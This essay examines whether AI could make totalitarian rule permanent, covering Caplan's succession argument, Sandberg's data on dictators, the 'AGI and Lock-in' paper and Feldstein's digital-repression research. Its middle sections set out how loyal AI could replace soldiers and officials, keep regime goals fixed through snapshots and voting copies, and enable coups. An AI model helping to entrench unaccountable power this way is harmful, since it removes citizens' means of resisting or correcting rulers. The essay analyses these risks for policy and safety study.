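# Stable totalitarianism: would AI make autocratic rule permanent?

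## Why totalitarian regimes have ended, and Bryan Caplan's argument that one could last

Stable totalitarianism means a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries or forever. No country has had one. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and the Soviet Union about seventy, and in China the most extreme period of Communist rule ended soon after Mao Zedong died in 1976. Since the 2000s, a few economists and philosophers have asked whether these regimes ended so soon because of something inherent in totalitarianism or only by chance. More recent writers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could remove the weaknesses that brought such regimes down.

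An autocracy is a government whose rulers the public cannot remove through free and fair elections. Most autocrats want to stay in power and will leave much of private life alone if it does not threaten them. A totalitarian regime is an autocracy that tries to control every part of its subjects' lives and beliefs. Lock-in is a broader term for an event after which some important feature of the future becomes very unlikely to change. A totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove would be an example of lock-in, as would a good constitution that nobody could ever amend.

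Two weaknesses of autocracies come up repeatedly in this debate. The succession problem is the risk that a ruler's successor will change the regime or lose control of it. Elite defection occurs when officers, officials or party leaders stop supporting the ruler.

Three claims about AI are easy to confuse: that it strengthens autocrats, that it makes their regimes last longer, and that it could make one permanent. Better tools against protesters make a ruler stronger, but his own generals may still depose him just as soon as they would have without those tools. And a regime that lasts ninety years instead of sixty has lasted longer without being permanent.

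Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, argued that a totalitarian regime could be permanent in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). His argument is about succession, and AI plays almost no part in it.

### Inherent or accidental

Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last, and asks whether this was inherent or accidental. If totalitarianism is short-lived by nature, it hardly belongs in a book about global catastrophes. But a later ruler could learn from these regimes' mistakes if they fell through bad luck and avoidable errors. He admits that the evidence is thin, because there are few cases and the Soviet bloc governments fell in such close connection that he counts them as one data point.

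Germany is Caplan's clearest case. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and Caplan sees every reason to think that a less aggressive Hitler would have ruled until he died. Hitler chose to go to war, though his generals wanted to be more cautious.

Stalin and Mao were less reckless abroad and ruled until they died. Caplan's argument centres on what happened in each country afterwards. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, kept the structure of the Soviet state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some of Stalin's critics publish. The party's own leadership now told the faithful that Stalin had been a tyrant. Other senior Communists later removed Khrushchev and shut down the discussion, but they did not bring back mass murder. As they aged, they ran short of reliable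 veterans of the Stalin years, and in 1985 they appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms led to larger and larger changes. The satellite states in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989 and the Soviet Union in 1991.

China changed faster. Within a few years of Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping had won the struggle for power, reduced the role of Maoist ideology in daily life and in effect privatised farming. China remained a dictatorship, but it went from totalitarian to what Caplan calls "authoritarian", meaning an autocracy that does not seek total control.

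Caplan rejects the objection that Communism simply did not work and that its failure forced the reformers to act. Communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and conditions were comparatively good when reform began. In his account, the new leaders could have carried on but were unwilling to accept the loss of lives and wealth. The Politburo could also have considered only hardliners for the top job in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

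The point about famine is strong evidence against the idea that misery leads ordinary people to overthrow such regimes. It is weaker evidence that economic failure was irrelevant, since Caplan himself argues that the elites lost heart because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier.

### The dilemma

Totalitarian governments limited contact with foreigners, but news still got in, and senior officials were the most likely to see foreign countries for themselves. The next leader would probably come from among these officials, who had the best reasons to stop believing in the system because they could compare it with the outside world.

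A regime can respond by closing itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. Caplan expects this to work for a few generations, but it leads to stagnation. Totalitarian societies are already poor at innovation, and one that cannot borrow ideas from abroad falls behind until its neighbours can remove the regime at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian regime therefore lasts only if each generation of leaders stays committed, and while freer and richer countries exist, it must either expose future leaders to them or fall behind. Ordinary autocracies have a much milder version of the problem. Many are tolerably prosperous, so their officials can travel without losing faith, and Caplan notes that this kind of autocracy has been quite durable.

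The dilemma disappears if no freer world exists to compare with or compete against. A global totalitarian state could stagnate safely. Caplan suggests it might even benefit from stagnation, because officials can apply the rule "avoid all change" far more reliably than a rule against only the changes that endanger the regime.

Caplan draws much of this from George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which three totalitarian superstates divide the world and fight a war that never ends. A theorist in the novel lists four ways a ruling group can fall: conquest from outside, revolt by badly governed masses, the rise of a strong and discontented middle group, and loss of its own confidence and will to govern. Caplan thinks the last is the one that matters, and quotes Orwell's warning about "the growth of liberalism and scepticism in their own ranks". He also borrows the novel's setting, arguing that a handful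 of totalitarian states could be nearly as stable as one, since officials who looked abroad would see the same poverty and each state would need to keep pace only with other stagnant ones. Secession would be the danger to such a world, because the more countries there are, the more likely it is that one liberalises and makes the others look bad.

### Two warnings

Caplan previewed the chapter on the economics blog Econlib (2005) and summarized its conclusions as two dangers: any technology that helps solve the problem of succession, and any political movement towards world government.

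Caplan's warning about technology does not include the telescreen, the device in *1984* that watches people in their homes. He writes that better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent but would probably not make totalitarianism last longer, because public dissent was never the main threat. After Stalin, the Soviet authorities kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand people a year. The main threat came from party members who hid their doubts for decades until they took power.

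So Caplan worries about technologies that would find such people or prevent them from existing. Brain scans might expose private doubts. Psychiatric drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive. A party could refuse membership to anyone with a genetic disposition to independent thinking, or the state could take over reproduction and breed loyal citizens. Technology could also keep the leader alive. If life extension had kept Stalin and Mao in peak condition, Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe they would still be in power.

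Caplan considers the objection that technology has so far worked against totalitarian regimes, since photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain to learn about the outside world and to organise. He grants that the effect of future inventions is hard to predict but says, with little argument, that they will probably eventually give such regimes what they need to be stable. His remedy is to leave the new technologies in private hands and watch governments closely. Parents who choose their children's traits, for example, will want many different things, whereas a government might want conformity.

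Caplan's case against world government follows from the dilemma, because other countries act as a check on totalitarian rule and a world state would remove them. He describes how a world government could form gradually, either because regional unions like the European Union merge or because a global environmental agency gains so much authority over national economies that it becomes a government. He does not expect a sudden conquest. He worries that exaggerated fear of some other catastrophe could speed up the process by becoming the reason to unite the world, and that the union could then decay into something worse than the original danger.

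In a footnote, Caplan answers two objections from Nick Bostrom, one of the volume's editors. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan replies that any world government would begin democratically anyway, and that he is worried about what it might become with no outside world left to check it. Bostrom also suggested that a country with a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI might use it to subdue everyone else. Caplan finds it highly implausible that one country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough.

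### The estimates

Caplan puts the probability at 5% that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He offers the figure as a disciplined guess. He also says how it would move if he learned certain things about the future:

| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No further information | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to choose | 3% |
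| The same screening, under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall during the thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

In Caplan's estimates, politics affects the risk of lasting totalitarianism far more than technology does. Control over genetic screening changes the risk by a factor of about three, while the number of countries changes it by a factor of 250.

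Caplan puts the risk at 25% under a single world state and 5% overall, which means he can put the chance of a single world state at no more than 20%, since a quarter of 20% is 5%. Yet in the same chapter he writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. Unless he means a loose union whose members still count as separate countries, his 5% is too low by his own reasoning.

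Caplan has since become more doubtful that a world government will form. In an interview on the Utilitarian Podcast from about 2022, he said it would be amazing if anyone could create one without a third world war, and pointed out that there are many more countries than there were fifty years earlier. He did not revise his 5% estimate, but someone who holds that view and accepts the table should arrive at a lower number. When the book came out, he wrote on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over this risk, and that nuclear war was the only danger in the volume that gave him pause.

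### How autocrats lose power

Caplan reasons from three or four regimes. Political scientists have records of hundreds of autocrats, and the records do not obviously support him.

In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Caplan said that if Stalin's research into life extension had worked, there would be an 80% chance that Stalin still ruled the Soviet Union. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, disagreed in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Sandberg had fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard statistical method, to databases of political leaders to estimate how factors such as age affect a ruler's chance of losing power at a given moment. In the model, authoritarian leaders who did not age stayed in power four years longer on average, on top of a typical rule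 of about twelve years.

The gain is small because old age seldom ends a dictator's rule. A new dictator is at high risk of losing power because he has many enemies. The risk falls as he gets rid of them, stays low for a time and then slowly rises, partly because he is getting older. Sandberg said that relatively few dictators die at home in bed and that most fall to the dangerous people around them. A ruler who never aged would still face this elite defection, and might face more of it from deputies who had given up hope of inheriting power.

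When his interviewer raised this result, Caplan answered that he did not see the pattern among "hardcore" totalitarian rulers. He argued that colleagues can topple a ruler before he has complete control, but not once anyone who criticizes him expects to die. The only exception he could name was Pol Pot, who had no nuclear weapons and was driven from power in Cambodia by a Vietnamese invasion. Caplan also pointed to how much depended on Stalin personally. Within weeks of his death, the leadership adopted policies that people would have been shot for suggesting while he was alive.

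He has a point about the reference class, because an average over all autocrats includes many insecure generals and is a poor guide to the rare ruler with total control. A commenter on the essay *Against immortality* made the same complaint in statistical terms, arguing that if 2% of dictators could hold on for a thousand years, data on ordinary dictators would probably not be rich enough to reveal it. But lasting that long would require a very large drop in risk. A ruler who lasts sixteen years on average has roughly a 6% chance of losing power each year. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, he would need to reduce that to about 0.07% and keep it there. Sandberg's result is evidence against life extension alone achieving this, but it leaves open whether life extension together with total control might.

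Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied dictators who died in office. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), they concluded that such deaths rarely lead to a new regime, although most other changes of leader do. Eleven of the 55 dictators then in power were 69 or older, and the two political scientists warned supporters of democracy not to expect much change when those rulers died.

This seems to count against the view that succession ends such regimes. Caplan's account of the Soviet Union and China already contains his best reply, which is that a regime can survive its leader's death and still stop being totalitarian. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 38 years after Stalin died, and the Chinese party is still in power fifty years after Mao. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz measure whether the autocracy continued, and by that measure both successions succeeded. Caplan's claim is about whether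 its totalitarian ambitions continued, and he sees these successions as the two great failures because the mass killing and the attempt to remake human beings stopped.

The reply works, but it means that the large datasets can't test his thesis, which then rests on the deaths of a few leaders, two of them Kims in North Korea. Observers expected the regime there to collapse in the 1990s, when Russian aid stopped, the less charismatic Kim Jong-il succeeded his father in 1994, and a famine killed more than a million people. *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* quotes the commander of American forces in Korea, who said in 1997 that the country would "disintegrate", and reports that a team of government and outside experts predicted the same year that it would collapse within five years. Instead, the regime passed to a third Kim in 2011. It has now lasted longer than the Soviet Union did, next door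 to a much richer and freer South Korea.

When Kim Jong-il died, Caplan told his children that anything might be happening in Pyongyang that night. After Kim Jong-un had his uncle executed, Caplan concluded that the new ruler was in control. On the Utilitarian Podcast, he gave 80% odds that Kim would rule for life. He said the North Koreans had perfected, or come close to perfecting, "the engineering design of tyranny", and that their nuclear arsenal might give the regime near immortality.

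This changes Caplan's argument in the 2008 chapter, where he held that stronger neighbours would overwhelm a closed country in the long run. Nuclear weapons weaken that half of the dilemma, because foreigners can no longer remove a backward regime at little risk once it has them. If he is right about North Korea, a totalitarian regime can get through at least two successions without brain scans, life extension or world government. To last a thousand years, it would have to get through thirty or forty.

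Meanwhile, autocrats are getting older even without a breakthrough. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Nyrup set out to test better medicine as one of the explanations.

### Caplan's view of AI

Later writers have treated AI as a solution to the succession problem, but Caplan has not. He has long dismissed the worry that AI is itself a danger. In 2017 he made a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity, and called that fear "fanciful" (Caplan, 2017). He paid Yudkowsky $100 up front and will receive $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. But he told the Utilitarian Podcast that he would change his mind a lot if a prediction market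 showed a 10% chance of very serious AI risk.

He has not changed it so far. In 2026 he made a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colburn, staking $250. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan still scoffs at the idea that AI will cause extinction, though he acknowledges that the technology has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected. He has also bet against economic upheaval. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

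These wagers concern extinction and economic growth, not whether AI would help a dictator, a subject on which he has sounded less sure. When 80,000 Hours asked him about China's plans to score citizens partly on their loyalty, he guessed that such a system would be about 25% worse than what totalitarian regimes already do, and a bigger step backwards for China, which had liberalised. Cheap mass surveillance seemed "pretty scary" to him if the government backed it with threats and stamped out rival credit ratings. He said he worries much less about merely authoritarian regimes, since people have lived under them for most of history and their lives still had meaning.

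## The argument that AI would make autocratic rule permanent

In Caplan's account, a totalitarian state has to choose each new leader from officials who may have secretly stopped believing in it. If AI systems did those officials' work, the state would no longer have this problem. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most detailed version of this argument, and several later writers rely on it. The paper covers any institution meant to last, whether a liberal democracy or a dictatorship.

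In this argument, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It does not have to be cleverer than people. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that its makers or owners intend, so a system aligned with a tyrant would reliably pursue his goals. Value drift is gradual change in the goals of a person, an institution or an AI system. To be permanent, a regime would have to prevent the kind of drift that occurred in the Soviet leadership between Stalin and Gorbachev.

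Finnveden and colleagues claim that AGI would make it technically possible to record a detailed set of goals without loss and to build an institution that competently pursues them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They begin by asking why states have been unstable so far.

### Four sources of instability

Foreign powers ended both Nazi Germany and the Aztec empire, and they can also unsettle a country without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Finnveden and colleagues respond that a world government, or something close to one, would leave no outsiders to intervene.

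AI contributes to this only indirectly. Rival powers might build AI systems that embody a compromise between them and arm those systems to enforce it, so that neither side has to trust the other to keep a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that AI might instead make one country so much stronger than the rest of the world combined that it becomes the world government in practice.

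Rulers also age and die. Caplan and Sandberg disagree about how much this matters, but Finnveden and colleagues' argument holds either way. An AI system has no natural lifespan, and if a regime keeps copies in many places, no single accident or assassination can destroy the system.

New technology and new ways of living can change what people value. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. This source of change would end if a civilisation ever ran out of major inventions to make. It might stop mattering sooner, because once a regime is dominant and can produce as many loyal AI systems as it likes, an invention is unlikely to help a powerless group enough to overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues concede that a regime that wanted to keep power, obey its people and leave their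 beliefs alone could still face awkward choices, since the people might come to want a different government. A totalitarian regime would avoid this conflict because it would not feel bound to obey its people or leave their beliefs alone.

The last source is rebellion at home. Sometimes the army or the police turn on the ruler, or stand aside while others do. Rebels have also defeated forces that stayed loyal. The proposed remedy is to replace soldiers and police with AI systems that share the regime's goals, in large enough numbers that no rebellion could succeed.

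### Enforcement without people who can refuse

A ruler needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out his orders, and any of them may refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators depend on a coalition of supporters who can abandon or overthrow them, and that this would no longer be true if AI aligned with the dictator's commands performed the key functions of the state. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, which draws largely on the paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the same point about armies, since soldiers may mutiny if they receive unlawful orders and a military force run by AI might lack that check.

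Refusal to obey can restrain a ruler even when it seldom happens. If he is unsure whether his troops will fire on a crowd, he may not risk giving the order, because a public refusal could end his rule.

Sandberg found that most dictators are removed by people around them, so AI could do most to lengthen a regime's life by replacing those people. Better surveillance of the public leaves them in place, because the ruler still depends on police to watch the cameras, and on the officers and ministers above them.

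However, AI would have to replace many workers besides soldiers, because a ruler with robot soldiers and human engineers would still depend on the engineers. Finnveden and colleagues include energy, manufacturing, intelligence and administration among the tasks that loyal AI would take over.

Ordinary people would also lose their leverage. Past regimes could terrorise their workers but still needed their labour. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025), Rose Hadshar argues that if machines did all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would be ineffective, because people would have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to match the regime's.

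Finnveden and colleagues also consider whether a regime could afford to have a human-level AI system watch every person constantly. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, on one estimate. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times world output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, and a hundredfold fall would reduce the cost to about 7% of 2022 output. They doubt that a dominant regime would need to watch everyone this closely, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

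Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, brought the argument about enforcement to a wider audience in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that autocracies today need humans to carry out their orders, that there are often limits to how inhumane those humans are willing to be, and that AI would remove those limits. He fears swarms of armed drones that could follow every citizen, personalised propaganda that influences people over years, and an AI strategic adviser, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

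Amodei also thinks a powerful AI system that read everyone's communications might be able to list the people who disagree with the government, even if they had never said so. Caplan expected ordinary surveillance to miss hidden doubters within the party. If Amodei is right, a party could identify members who might become reformers like Gorbachev without using a brain scanner.

Amodei also doesn't think permanent autocracy requires a single world government. If several autocratic powers had equally strong AI, none could conquer the others, but each could hold down its own population, which would have no powerful AI of its own. This resembles the world of *1984*, which Caplan thought nearly as stable as a single state. Amodei is less confident than Caplan in nuclear deterrence, however. He suspects that a country with far better AI might find its enemies' submarines or disable their warning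 satellites. North Korea's arsenal would then protect the Kims less well than Caplan supposes.

Amodei has a commercial interest in one of his remedies, denying advanced chips to China, because Anthropic has competitors there. But he also names AI companies among the groups that might misuse the technology. His essay is mostly about why such a regime would be hard to overthrow, and he says little about what would keep its goals the same for centuries, which a permanent regime would also need.

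The argument supports permanent autocracy better than permanent totalitarianism. Twentieth-century totalitarian regimes policed belief partly because they depended on believers. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a regime with truly loyal AI would have little reason to control ideas, since the people who held them could not threaten it. Hadshar likewise notes that leaders who were certain of staying in power would lose the rational incentive to restrict speech or torture dissidents, though they might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. Whether the regime still tried to control its subjects' whole lives would depend on what its founder wanted.

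### Rule that outlives the ruler

The written instructions a founder leaves behind cannot cover every situation that arises after his death. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, whose authors still influence the world although nobody can ask them about a moral dilemma that a new technology has created. A ruler with AGI could leave behind a mind that answers questions. It might be an emulation of his own brain, meaning a computer simulation detailed enough to think as he would, or an AI system that had spent years questioning him about difficult cases. When something unforeseen happened, the regime could start up a fresh copy, explain the situation and ask for a decision.

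Keeping the file intact is the easy part. Computers store information as discrete digits, so they can detect and repair small random errors by comparing copies. Doing the same for a long computation takes little extra work, because the work added per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Copies on several continents would protect the regime against fires and earthquakes, so the remaining threats would be a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack.

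Keeping the goals of a working system fixed is harder, because a system that runs a country has to learn, and learning may change those goals. Human values seem to be closely connected to habits and intuitions that change with experience. If AI systems are similar, keeping a perfect copy of the original file will not stop the goals of the systems in daily use from changing.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several defences. A regime could often reset its systems to an earlier version that it had tested thoroughly. For jobs that need long experience, it could have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones. An AI engineer might spend months on a weapon, for example, while copies that had spent far less time on it approved each new design. The regime could also keep testing its systems in simulated crises.

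MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the idea with a regime that takes a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and continually replaces its AI workforce with fresh copies. Caplan's account of the ageing Politburo shows why this would appeal to a regime. With a snapshot of a loyal Stalinist model from 1950, the Soviet regime could have had as many unchanged copies as it wanted in 1985.

If all this failed, a regime could still avoid situations in which drift occurs. It could ban the kinds of philosophy that made its systems doubt its principles, or stop technological change altogether, as Caplan's world state might, so that few new dilemmas arose. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so while stagnating completely.

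### Majority voting and shared flaws

Another of their defences is to put important decisions to a vote among many AI systems. Suppose each copy gets a yes-or-no question wrong 1% of the time, and each errs independently of the others. Three copies reach the wrong verdict only if at least two of them err, which has a probability of about 0.03% (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 for exactly two, plus 0.01³ for all three). With five copies, at least three must err, and the probability falls to about 0.001%.

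The result depends on the copies making mistakes independently. If they all have the same flaw and are given a question that triggers it, they will vote unanimously for the wrong answer. The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of a shared flaw that misleads every copy 0.1% of the time, with independent mistakes accounting for the rest of the 1% error rate.

| Copies voting | Wrong verdicts if all errors are independent | Wrong verdicts if a flaw shared by all copies strikes 0.1% of the time |
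|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

If the copies share a flaw, adding more of them cannot bring the error rate below 0.1%. In a regime that makes a hundred critical decisions a year, five copies with the shared flaw would get one wrong every ten years, compared with about every thousand years for five independent copies.

Finnveden and colleagues recommend using voting only to correct drift that is effectively random. They would give the copies slightly different backgrounds and present the evidence to them in different orders, so that they do not all make the same mistakes. That should help with mistakes that come from experience, but it cannot remove a fault the copies inherited from the original system.

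The snapshot makes this problem worse. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, every soldier and official is a copy of the same model, so they all share any flaw in it, and each reset restores that flaw. An enemy who found a message that turned one copy against the ruler might be able to turn them all, whereas a plotter in a human army has to win over colonels one at a time. The ruler could use several separately designed models instead, but he would then have to make sure each one was loyal.

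### What the argument takes for granted

Finnveden and colleagues argue that permanent institutions are feasible, but say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They also make two very large assumptions.

One is a solution to alignment. They acknowledge that nobody has one yet, but suspect that enough time and effort would produce it. If nobody finds one and people keep building more capable AI, they think misaligned AI systems may end up ruling the world. They are less sure about alignment and drift than about storing information or defending a dominant regime, and say they cannot rule out every source of drift.

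The other assumption is that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Most of their argument about crushing rebels and surviving new inventions depends on this. Even then, they worry about cybersecurity, since a world with one centre of power might be vulnerable to a single hack that a more divided world would survive. Leaving aside the chance of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be made to last a trillion years.

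They do make one point about likelihood, which is that a regime would not need to be permanent from the start. It could spend enough on stability to expect a few more decades in power, use those decades to extend its prospects to a few centuries, and so on. This is the best argument anyone has offered that AI could make a regime permanent by first making it last longer. But the regime would have to survive each stage with the technology it had at the time, and its AI would be least reliable in the early stages.

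### The 80,000 Hours estimate

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024) estimates a 25% chance that technology, particularly AI, will make permanent rule technically possible within roughly a century, a 25% chance that some leader or group will then try to use it, and a 5% chance that they will gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.3%. Caplan's 5% estimate covers a thousand years, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.3%.

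80,000 Hours is very unsure of all three numbers and says that the last could be much higher or lower. The result moves in direct proportion to it:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Risk over a century |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06%, or 1 in 1,600 |
| 5% (the 80,000 Hours figure) | 0.3%, or 1 in 320 |
| 20% | 1.25%, or 1 in 80 |
| 50% | 3.1%, or 1 in 32 |
| 100% | 6.25%, or 1 in 16 |

The last factor combines two very different achievements, getting ahead of every rival and then staying in power permanently. *AGI and Lock-in* addresses the second. A reader fully convinced by it could still keep the 5% as the chance that a dictator gets ahead of every rival.

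The middle factor, a one in four chance that at least one autocrat would try a working method of permanent rule, looks low. The same article describes Chinese emperors who drank elixirs of immortality, and reports that Kim Il-sung received blood transfusions from young Koreans in the hope of living longer. About half the world's countries are autocracies, and only one of their rulers would have to try it. Raising the factor to 100% would bring the total to 1.25%.

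The 5% counts only regimes that get ahead of everyone else, so the calculation also leaves out a totalitarian government that might entrench itself in one large country without a decisive advantage over its rivals, using technology it had bought, copied or stolen. Yet 80,000 Hours suggests that taking over a single powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Entrenchment in one country is easier than world domination, but the regime would still have neighbours, and it could not rely on Finnveden and colleagues' answer to foreign intervention.

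## Digital repression today: Steven Feldstein's findings and later tests

The argument for permanent rule depends on loyal machine soldiers and officials, which governments do not yet have. But governments already use facial recognition, spyware and censorship software, and some autocracies have used digital tools against their opponents for two decades. That is long enough for researchers to test whether such tools strengthen autocrats and, with less confidence, whether they make regimes last longer.

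### Feldstein's account

Digital repression is the use of digital technology to deter opposition by watching, censoring, manipulating or punishing people. In *The Rise of Digital Repression*, Steven Feldstein (2021) divides it into surveillance, censorship, social manipulation and disinformation, internet shutdowns, and the targeted persecution of people for what they do online. These categories overlap. For example, a government that buries a critic's posts under thousands of pro-government ones is both spreading disinformation and censoring the critic.

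Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, built indexes of how much digital repression countries practise and how much they are capable of, and did field research in Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia. He concluded that technology changes how governments repress people, but politics explains which governments do it. Rulers adopt digital tools to stay in office, and the heaviest users are governments that already censor speech, ban parties and stop groups from organising. In an interview with the United States Institute of Peace, he calls this link causal.

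If he is right, the effect of the tools themselves is hard to measure. A regime that buys spyware has usually been jailing its opponents for years, and the jailing may do more than the spyware to keep it in power.

Feldstein also thinks the effect depends on the state's existing capacity. In China and Russia, which have large and skilled security services, he expects digital tools to transform the state's ability to track opponents and break up protests. He expects a much smaller effect in Bangladesh or Uganda, where the security forces lack discipline and few people are trained to analyse the information and act on it.

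His three case studies differ a good deal. Thailand's government had a long tradition of censorship and extended it to the internet for domestic reasons, with little influence from China or the United States. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Feldstein says that many autocrats promise elites economic growth in exchange for political control, and that the Thai government avoids some measures if business leaders fear they would drive away foreign investors. He calls this the "dictator's digital dilemma".

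Rodrigo Duterte, the elected president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, relied mainly on disinformation and on harassing his critics online. Feldstein regards the surveillance system that Chinese companies were installing in Manila as secondary, though the press covered it widely. Duterte spread most of his propaganda through Facebook, an American platform.

Ethiopia's government shut down the internet when it faced unrest. Opposition groups used physical networks instead to pass on reports of abuses, and Feldstein credits these groups with forcing a change of leader. In *How Dictators' Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices*, he names Armenia, Sudan and The Gambia as other places where digital repression failed.

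Chinese companies have a large presence in Ethiopia too, but Feldstein thinks digital repression abroad depends more on conditions in the buyer's country than on China. He thinks China sells the technology mostly for money, in competition with Western and Israeli firms.

Feldstein treats Xinjiang, the Uyghur homeland in western China, as the frontier of digital repression because the authorities there have combined mass surveillance, online censorship, DNA collection and AI in a single system of control. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, describe gated neighbourhoods where facial recognition software determines who may pass and whom the police will detain. The state has put more than a million Uyghurs in "reeducation" camps, and it combines data on people's religious practices with their phone records and genetic information.

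This comes much closer to totalitarianism than anything in Feldstein's three case studies, since the authorities want to change what Uyghurs believe as well as stop them from resisting. But camps on that scale need thousands of guards. In Xinjiang, AI has made human enforcers more effective without removing the regime's need for them.

Feldstein advises civil society groups to find foreign allies who can press for sanctions, and to experiment with ways around censorship and shutdowns, as the Ethiopians did. He expects the advantage to keep shifting between governments and their opponents. For example, activists used social media to organise the Arab uprisings of 2011, and governments then learned to track them on the same platforms. On this view, digital technology has helped autocrats lately but gives them no permanent advantage.

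### How many countries use AI surveillance

In 2019, Feldstein found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. His updated *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index* (2022) covers 179 countries and four types of system, including facial recognition, smart policing and social media monitoring. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) puts the number of countries using AI surveillance at 97, of which 52 were democracies.

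These figures show where someone has documented the technology. They do not separate lawful from unlawful uses, so a country whose police use facial recognition under a judge's supervision counts the same as one whose police use it to find protesters. Part of the rise from 75 to 97 may also come from better reporting. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, published by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, argued that AI cameras were already far more widely available in 2019 than Feldstein's count suggested. The 2022 figure is more than four years old and is probably too low as well. More than half of the countries using the technology were democracies, so a government's purchase of AI surveillance is a poor sign that it is becoming an autocracy.

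### Fewer protests and cheaper repression

Police tend to buy surveillance systems in places where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might therefore find more protest where there is more surveillance, even if surveillance reduces protest.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, used the weather to get around this problem. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 and matched them with local government contracts for facial recognition AI. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang Province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people. Local police bought more AI in the quarter after an outbreak of unrest.

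Beraja and colleagues then identified the weather that made local unrest more likely on days when there was unrest elsewhere in the country. Thunder and rain were among the best predictors. The same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition, as would be expected if the technology deters people. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ) in the stock of police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by at least half, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

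The weather is effectively random, but the amount of AI that police had bought is not, and cities with more of it may differ in other ways. This is less worrying because AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no similar effect, and a history of unrest did not explain the result either. The evidence that police AI reduced unrest is therefore fairly good. Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs, which is some evidence that it saved labour. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

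In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) studied an earlier Chinese system, the Golden Shield Project. It links police databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, and its second phase added street cameras. If someone on the police blacklist buys a train ticket to Beijing to deliver a petition, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip.

Xu argues that people who fear punishment hide their opinions. A ruler who cannot tell determined opponents from people who are merely discontented has to buy off everyone, for example with welfare spending. Surveillance lets the ruler identify and arrest the determined opponents and spend less on the rest. Xu therefore predicted that surveillance would increase arrests and reduce welfare spending.

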